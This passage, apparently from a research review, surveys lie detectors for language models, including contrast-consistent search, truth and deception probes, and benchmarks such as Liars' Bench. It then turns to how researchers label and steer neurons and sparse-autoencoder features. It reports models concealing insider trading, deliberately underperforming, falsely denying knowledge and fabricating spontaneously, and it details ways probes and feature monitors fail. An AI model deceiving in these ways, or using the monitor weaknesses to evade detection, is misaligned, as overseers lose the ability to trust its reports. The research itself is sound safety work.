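A common definition counts a model's statement as a lie if it contradicts what the same model consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Repeating a myth that the model learned as fact is then an honest error. Statements a model makes while playing a flat-earther are harder to classify. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) call such statements lies because they contradict what the model says in its default role of helpful assistant. They use this definition because a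 falsehood can harm users whatever led the model to write it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, which means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They doubt that a model playing a part is doing this, any more than an actor is.

The remark about yesterday is deceptive, but it isn't a lie by this definition. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, so a detector of falsehoods has nothing to find in them.

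### Contrast-consistent search

One way to build a truth detector is to train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false, but people make labelling mistakes and can't label statements whose truth only the model knows. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

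The researchers turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activation at the end of each. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average of

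[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises indecision. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The first term is then (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both produces a loss of 0.25, and giving 0.99 and 0.01 produces a loss of only 0.0001. But 0.01 and 0.99 produce the same low loss, because the formula doesn't include the right answer. Burns and colleagues took a high probability to mean either "right" or "wrong", whichever gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

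Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after the researchers adjusted the cut-off so that each model gave both answers equally often. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also seemed to find knowledge that one model's answers concealed. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Such prompts did not mislead most of the other models, so this test revealed little about them.

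### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula can't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term is (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe that only checks whether the number of letters is even would therefore score perfectly.

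The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can compute them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. On ordinary prompts, CCS learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The distinction a CCS probe learned depended on its random starting values.

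Real datasets wouldn't contain a stray "Banana", so the researchers also tried a more natural insertion, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies, though they did well on other topics.

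These probes may be reading the model's representation of what Alice believes. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the prompt states her opinion, the probe may register only whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice. Either way, it has missed the sentiment of the review. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the sentiment was still decodable, and the search without labels had found a more prominent property instead.

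They also found that principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation and ignores consistency, made much the same predictions as CCS. The consistency requirement in the CCS formula apparently contributed little to its results. CCS had found right answers in 2022 because the right answer was often the most prominent difference between the activations.

### Negated facts

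Training a probe on labelled statements doesn't guarantee that it detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters, using labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The last-layer probe was 82.6% accurate on scientific facts, a topic absent from its training data, but 40.8% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

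A probe that found no signal would be right about half the time, but this one scored below 50% because it tended to give negated sentences the labels that were correct for the originals. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53 to 60%, depending on the layer.

They also trained CCS on pairs of statements and their negations. The probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57%. In two of the three layers, the probes gave an average probability of at least 0.97 to sentences without a negation and at most 0.04 to sentences with one. The probes had learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this.

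Better data could fix that particular error. A deeper difficulty is that other properties obey the same logic as truth. For a statement x and any property P, such as being commonly believed,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x or not P) = 1

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" is as consistent as a probe for "true". Labelled examples can't easily separate the two either, because researchers can only label statements whose truth people agree on.

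### A truth direction that survives negation

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) replied that the statements used in earlier studies were confusing and not varied enough. They wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with their opposites, and tested three Llama 2 models on them. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated along the same direction. Probes trained on both kinds together were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations in both models.

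The probes might still have been following how likely a sentence is. Negated statements help to test this because the likely ones are often false. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Across negated city statements, truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.63. Marks and Tegmark trained a control probe to separate likely from unlikely text, using text that made no factual claims. It did worse than chance on some datasets where likely statements tend to be false, so likelihood can't explain how well the truth probes transferred.

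For causal evidence, they asked the models to label translations as TRUE or FALSE and shifted the activations at the end of each statement along the probe's direction. Let d be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements. The effect of the shift on false statements is

(d_shifted − d_false) / (d_true − d_false)

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion model, the difference between the average activations for true and false city statements, negations included, had an effect of 0.85. A direction fitted to the same statements by logistic regression, the standard way of training a linear probe, had an effect of only 0.33, although it classified translations about as accurately.

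The control direction for likely text, obtained by the same averaging, had an effect of 0.70, close to the truth direction's 0.85. The choice of test may explain this, because likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 among the translations used. Repeating the intervention on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would show whether the model responds to likelihood or truth. Without that test, the transfer results are better evidence for a truth direction than the interventions are. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

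A model might represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Later it learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions of the text that followed.

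### From false statements to deceptive answers

A model that registers a statement as false while reading it isn't lying, so a lie detector also has to work on what the model writes. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known probe of this kind in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model is instructed to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, and the same factual statement follows in both cases. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. It never receives the statement's last five tokens, which usually determine whether the statement is true. Because the words are identical in both cases, the probe has to rely on what the instruction changed in the model.

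The detector reached AUCs above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation, but it sometimes flagged completely honest responses. A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless in practice, where lies are rare. If one response in a thousand is a lie, a detector that flags 1% of honest responses raises about ten false alarms for every lie.

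Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 variants of this probe on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, far more than the layer or the training facts did. Across ten test sets, the original wording had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, had 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each test set raised the average to 0.797. They concluded that different kinds of deception need different probes.

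That last figure is an upper limit, because they chose the best alternative in each case after seeing the results. The largest gain was on a set of lies told under pressure, where the original probe scored 0.374 and the best alternative scored 0.697. Reversing the original probe's verdicts would have given 0.626, which is a simpler explanation for part of that gain.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that two kinds of deception can share a signal inside a model even when a probe trained on one fails to transfer to the other. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B, and its AUC on deliberate underperformance was 0.606. When they restricted the same training data to about 14 directions, chosen using labelled examples from the test set, the AUC rose to 0.832. When a language model chose the directions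 from descriptions instead, the AUC was only 0.662, which suggests that the shared signal is hard to find without labelled examples of the second kind of deception.

### Wrong answers in the right brackets

Von Klinski and colleagues examined what such probes detect instead. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half came from the models acting as ordinary assistants, and half from the same models playing one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated the two groups well. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones came with an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting that instruction.

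The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same instruction, so the flat-earther now sometimes said that the Earth is round. They also built tests in which truth conflicts with some other property. In one, earlier examples in the prompt show wrong answers being rewarded, which makes a wrong answer more likely than the right one. In another, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where guessing would score 0.5.

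| What the probe was trained on | Separate instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood test | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
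| Facts, some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the brackets test, the first four probes nearly always scored "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)". They scored obedience as if it were honesty, perhaps because models learn in training that honesty is one of the rules they should follow.

Obedience to the instruction explains the "Did you lie?" probe's low score on the flat-earther test better than the character's beliefs do. If lying is defined relative to the character, the flat-earther lies by saying that the Earth is round, which could be a defence of the probes. But in another test, the prompt says that the character privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and doesn't tell the model to say so. The probe scored 0.993 on this test, so it wasn't following the character's beliefs.

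The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training included questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, with the right answers still labelled true, so its perfect score on the brackets is unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the characters is more impressive because none of them appeared in its training. Other confusions probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the special tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same instruction, and nobody has explained why.

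### Lies that nobody asked for

In most of these training sets, a model deceives because someone told it to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed lies in Llama 3.1 70B with lies the model told when a scenario only gave it an incentive to deceive. Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with 98.0% accuracy. Probes trained on instructed deception reached a best accuracy of 89.3% on spontaneous deception, and those trained on instructed examples to classify types of deception identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

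The directions for spontaneous and instructed fabrication were related but far from identical, with a cosine of 0.519 (identical directions would give 1, and random ones about 0.01). Steering showed a different pattern from detection. On a scale from 0 to 100, adding the instructed direction raised fabrication in the spontaneous scenarios from 6.2 to 84.8, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9. As with the truth directions, the directions that steered best were not good detectors. They came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (53.0% accuracy).

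Some of the difference between the two sets of probes may come from their labels. Luikham labelled the instructed answers according to the instructions, but used a language model to judge which spontaneous answers were deceptive. Its judgements on fabrication matched a human reader's in 85% of sampled cases.

### The same denial, true or false

*Liars' Bench* is a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open models. In some of the lies, a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question that it has shown it can answer. The same model says this honestly, in the same words, about questions it can't answer, so a reader can't identify these lies from the text alone. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model reading the transcripts was the best detector on the benchmark overall but couldn't detect these lies. Most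 probes trained on pairs of instructions did little better than guessing across the benchmark when their thresholds were set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

On the false denials, one probe in the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at that setting. Its AUC was only slightly higher than the 0.916 obtained by checking whether a reply denies knowledge, which requires no activations. That check works well because nearly all the lies deny knowledge and few of the honest answers do.

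Al Zami and colleagues proposed measuring a persona direction and a knowledge direction separately. The persona direction is the model's average activation when it plays deceptive characters minus its average when it plays honest ones. For the knowledge direction, they wrote the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Because the denial is always the same, its wording can't produce the difference.

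They then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", 78 of them lies and 112 honest. The three main persona directions had AUCs of 0.712 to 0.721, while the best 2.5% of 1,000 random directions exceeded 0.733. The persona directions had been responding mostly to the wording of denials. The knowledge direction reached 0.793. It also beat the random directions clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies.

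This is the right kind of control, but the lies and the honest denials still answer different questions, so the direction may respond to the kind of question instead of to what the model knows. A classifier given only the text could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions 95% of the time.

Neither direction is ready to use as an alarm. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors compared caught even half of the lies on any model. In a public competition, the sum of the two directions would have placed 16th of 30. The winning method among those with access to activations was to have the suspect model judge its own transcript, which is behavioural evidence.

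### Who decides that the model lied?

Every score in this section depends on labels that say which answers were lies, and researchers usually get those labels as follows.

1. They ask the model a question in a neutral setting and treat its consistent answer as its belief.
2. They ask again in a setting that encourages lying.
3. If the answers conflict, they label the second one a lie.
4. They score the detector by its agreement with these labels.

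The method assumes that the model keeps its belief when the setting changes. Smith and colleagues show that it may not. When Gemini was told in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed which model Gemini believed it was, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

Other prompts lead models to write fiction. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent who guards classified documents and must tell the President whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro put stage directions about the agent's rigid posture between lines of dialogue, so it was apparently writing a scene, but the benchmark would label its answer dishonest. Larger models also tended to rate these prompts as implausible when asked, which is a form of test recognition,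 a problem that also complicates other safety evaluations.

Some false answers are more like reflexes than attempts to deceive. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. When a user who claimed to be making a weapon asked Gemma 3 27B a question about viruses that it had to answer with a single letter, it often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the plan. A model that was trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation.

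The labels used to test lie detectors rest on behaviour, but people want these detectors for cases where behaviour can't be trusted. If a probe disagrees with a label, the score doesn't show which is wrong. Written reasoning helps when a model states its intention to deceive, but a detector tested only on such cases may work only on lies that the model has admitted in writing.

A model's actions can provide better labels than its statements. Levinstein and Herrmann note that we credit people with beliefs partly because of what they do, such as how they invest. A model that buys shares after an insider tip and then tells its manager it had no tip has used the information it denies having, in the same setting. To distinguish strategic lying from a reflex, Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the model has reason to believe and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If the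 model has reason to believe the manager already knows about the tip, a strategic liar has less reason to deny it, while a reflex would produce the same denial.

Researchers can also train models to lie and check separately what those models believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) concluded that most existing models trained to lie didn't verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. They trained 13 new ones whose written reasoning provides evidence of that belief. This evidence is still behavioural, but it comes from the same setting as the lie. When a prompt asked for the lie, detectors had worked better on more capable models, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the new trained liars.

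A stronger test would teach two copies of a model different sets of invented facts, confirm that each copy acts on its own set, and give both the same incentive to deny knowing any of the facts. When asked about a fact that only one copy had learned, both would write the same denial, but only that copy would be lying. The researchers would know which copy was lying because they chose what to teach each one. If a detector fixed in advance picked out the lying copy for questions from either set, its success could not be explained by the wording, the question or obedience to the prompt.

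## What a feature means: labels for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers choose what a lie-detecting probe should find before they train it, but they have to work out what a neuron or sparse-autoencoder feature represents after training. Someone who labels a feature "war" may be making up to three claims: that the feature is active on texts about war (a claim about input), that increasing its activation makes the model write about war (a claim about output), and that it represents the concept of war. The claim about the concept is the strongest, because it implies that the feature is active wherever the model deals with war, in any kind of text, and that the model uses it as information about war.

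In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Increasing its activation, however, made the model write about war. Either result alone would have produced a misleading label, because together they suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

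Researchers usually label a feature by running a large collection of text through the model, picking out the passages on which the feature is most active, and asking a person or a language model what those passages have in common. This supports a claim about the feature's highest values on that collection. It leaves out weaker activations, other kinds of text, and the feature's effect on the model's output.

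### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend heavily on the text used to study it. BERT is an early language model from Google. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described events and opened with a date, while those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

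Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in 14% of the randomly drawn sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, an arbitrary weighted sum of all the neurons. A clear pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a special unit of meaning.

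Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one collection have little in common with those in another. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

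### GPT-4's labels on new sentences

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the labelling of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron based on the text that activated it most strongly, then used the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of several excerpts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

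Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels from the best-scoring 0.6%. They treated each label as a prediction that the neuron is active on everything that fits the label and on nothing else. Precision is the share of words fitting the label that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of words activating the neuron that fit the label.

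One of the labels was "days of the week". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test contains 20 sentences naming a day and the neuron is active on the day in 12 of them. Suppose it is also active on 12 words that aren't days. Then

precision = 12 / 20 = 0.60

recall = 12 / (12 + 12) = 0.50

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 / (0.60 + 0.50), or about 0.55. The real neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". The day names that didn't activate it had no "on" before them, as in a sentence beginning "Thursday is usually reserved". But "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" did activate it, so the preposition doesn't fully explain its activity either.

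Across the 300 labels, average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels contained some information. But they were wrong too often to rely on. Some neurons were active on the opposite of their label. One that GPT-4 had labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" responded about as strongly to "drastic" and "major".

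A label can score highly and still fail because the score comes from only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". The error would show up only if one of the random excerpts mentioned 2001. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions it, the chance of finding the error is about 0.5%.

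### Swapping the neurons

A label that predicts a neuron's activity may still be wrong about what the neuron does, so Huang and colleagues also tested labels by changing neurons' activations. When a text says that yesterday was Wednesday and stops just before naming today, GPT-2 XL continues with "Thursday". If certain neurons represent the day, replacing their activations with those from the same text with "Friday" in place of "Wednesday" should make the model answer "Saturday".

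The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so they swapped groups. They chose the neurons by the score of a relevant GPT-4 label, by how closely their activity followed the relevant words, or at random. On most tasks, swapping neurons with high-scoring labels changed the answer about as rarely as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons that followed the words closely changed it much more often.

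Swapping one neuron is a harsh test, because even a correct label would fail it if hundreds of neurons had the same function. The group results are harder to explain this way, because neurons with larger effects existed and could be identified with a simple correlation but not with GPT-4's labels. Choosing neurons to edit at random would usually have worked as well as using the labels.

### Features that detect and features that produce

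Sparse autoencoders promised better units, because a neuron often mixes several concepts. But their features can also be active on one thing and produce another. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens it would promote most if it fed directly into the model's output step. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they raise the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and compute

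S = P(raised) − P(normal), where P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.

A feature in layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering did not visibly change the model's output. Under strong steering, the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at the right strength made the model write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

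The "primary" feature shows why failed steering doesn't refute a label. Steering with the feature made the model continue as though it had just read the word "primary". The label correctly described the input that activates the feature, but expecting the model to write "primary" assumed that the label also described the feature's effect on output.

Features rarely score high on both detecting input and promoting output. Those in the first half of the network mostly detect input, those in the last third mostly promote output, and those in between tend to score low on both. Researchers usually choose a feature by the texts that activate it, and such features often have little effect on the output, which explains many steering failures. The evidence for the "rabbit" features behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhyme is stronger because suppressing them changed the rhyme.

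Labels can also come from a feature's effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write labels from either the tokens that a feature promotes directly or the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is raised. To test whether a label described the feature's effect on output, they showed a judge three sets of texts, one that the studied model wrote while the labelled feature was raised and two that it wrote while random features were raised. The judge had to pick the set that fitted the label, and would be right a third of the time by guessing. For one group of features in Gemma-2 2B, the judge picked the right set in 49% of cases with labels based on activating texts and in 57% with labels based on promoted tokens. Text-based labels were better at predicting which new sentences would activate a feature, and labels that combined the two kinds of evidence generally did best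 on both tests.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar in 41 cases and had no clear relation in 13, and in the rest one label broadened or completed the other. The researchers compared only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common across all features.

Labels based on output also helped with "dead" features, which had never been active on the texts used for labelling. Prompts built from the tokens each feature promotes activated 62% of the dead features sampled from the vectors passed between layers, but only 9% of those from the small networks inside the layers. Each feature had up to 1,600 chances to activate, and any activation counted, so this shows that many of the features weren't dead but doesn't confirm their labels.

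### The steering grid

Steering a feature alone and at one strength tests only part of what it does, even when the test succeeds. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, treat that test as one cell of a grid. The columns are steering strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The rows are a single feature, several features together, and a random direction that distorts the activations by the same amount.

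The researchers began with a feature of Qwen3-1.7B they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active on answers that began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered the model with this feature at five strengths while asking it questions such as "Are you sentient?" For comparison, the table includes a feature that behaved as expected. For that feature, they counted philosophical words in the model's answers to six other prompts. Three were open-ended questions about the model's interests, and three were practical requests, such as how to change a flat tyre.

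| Feature and what was counted | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI self-disclaimer": disclaimers | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| "Humans creating art": philosophical vocabulary | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

Raising the feature made disclaimers rarer, which should not have happened if the first label correctly described the feature's effect on output. At +500, the model instead described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

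At that strength, however, only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. A common automatic check for broken text, which looks for very short answers and runs of the same word, flagged none of them.

Steering against a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner example, with about 89% of answers intact. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share of answers using a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The label predicts the drop in disclaimers but not the change of voice, so this example partly agrees with it. The earlier example contradicts the label, but its text was damaged. A feature's strength also can't fall below zero, so strong steering against it can push activations into states that the feature never describes. A check of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent switches, and nobody knows how common they are.

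Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then steered against three Qwen features at once, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". The features' directions are nearly perpendicular. Steering against any one of them at −500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but steering against all three sometimes left only the form of a recipe, with codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content. These placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 answers across all prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by the same amount and none of 360 when the researchers used five other sets of three features.

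The damage therefore depends on these particular directions, and the three labels give no reason to expect an effect on soup recipes. It is less certain that the features cause the damage only in combination, because steering against three features pushes the model harder than steering against one. When the researchers pushed about as hard against the philosophy feature alone, 1 of 90 answers contained placeholders, and with so few cases the difference from 7 of 72 is uncertain. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing equally hard against one feature damaged the text about as much as pushing against three.

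### Why "starts with S" is silent on "short"

A feature may match its label on most words but stay inactive on a few that clearly fit the label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that mark a word's first letter. One seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short". The model could still name the first letter of "short", and a probe could decode it.

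The information was in another feature, which responds to forms of the word "short". Ablating that feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. Once the researchers removed the part of it in the probe's "starts with S" direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. They call this absorption because the specific feature has taken over part of the general one's role.

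Absorption follows from the penalty on feature strength in the training objective. Suppose s and w are perpendicular vectors of length 1, representing "starts with S" and "short", and the activation for "short" is s + w. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each vector needs both at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ, where λ is the penalty per unit of strength. It could instead learn a single feature in the direction (s + w)/√2, which reconstructs the activation equally well at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours keeping the general "starts with S" feature inactive on "short".

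Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Papers on new designs, such as *Tree SAE* (2026) and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), still use the first-letter test to measure absorption.

Reading a feature's strongest examples can't reveal absorption, because those examples leave out words that fit the label but don't activate the feature. Huang and colleagues' precision test could reveal it because it starts with words that fit the label. Absorption is a problem for monitoring a model through its features. If one kind of deception has its own feature, a general "deception" feature may be inactive when that kind occurs, so its inactivity would be poor evidence that the model is being honest.

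### Labels from networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how labels would score in a network that had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. A language model labelled a sample of the features, then used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text had activated the feature.

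In many settings, especially in larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

The control suggests that the random networks did so well because random weights still turn the same word into a similar vector each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to that word, and a label such as "the word 'most'" would accurately describe what activates it, even though the network has learned no concept. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks were usually active on one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of trained networks were less tied to particular tokens. The average label scores didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to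 show that autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing.

### Can well-chosen features steer a model?

The best-known negative result about steering with sparse autoencoders comes from AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model has to follow an instruction while the researchers steer it towards a concept. A language model gives the answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The table shows results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. LoRA is a supervised method that trains a small set of additional weights.

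| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement from choosing features by output score, but this compares their filtered features with AxBench's published figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the score rose by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other, so other differences in method account for part of the gain. The filtered scores also leave out the features that did worst on the output test.

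In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen claimed in the full title of *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. They took their labels from the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens in other posts. After removing rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, the chosen features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting.

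This is good evidence that some labels are right about both input and output. Leaving out the output score made little difference, so carefully matching features to labelled posts was often enough to find one with the corresponding effect. Matching a feature to the topic of a whole post is a different measure from matching it to individual tokens, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that input and output features rarely coincide.

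The comparison with LoRA favours the autoencoders more than it appears to, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that their features matched best and chose a separate steering strength for each one, while AxBench fixed its concepts in advance. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, which suggests that the concepts were easier. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 randomly chosen features under their public labels, the scores were about as low as AxBench had reported. The autoencoders they used have about 131,000 features each, so a selection of 50 shows that good labels exist but is little evidence about the typical label.

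## Concepts in superhuman game players: chess, Hex and Go

Concepts in board games are easier to study than concepts like war, because the rules determine which moves win. People disagree about what counts as war, so it is hard to prove that a feature labelled "war" has missed a case. In board games, researchers can also set up positions that no sensible player would reach.

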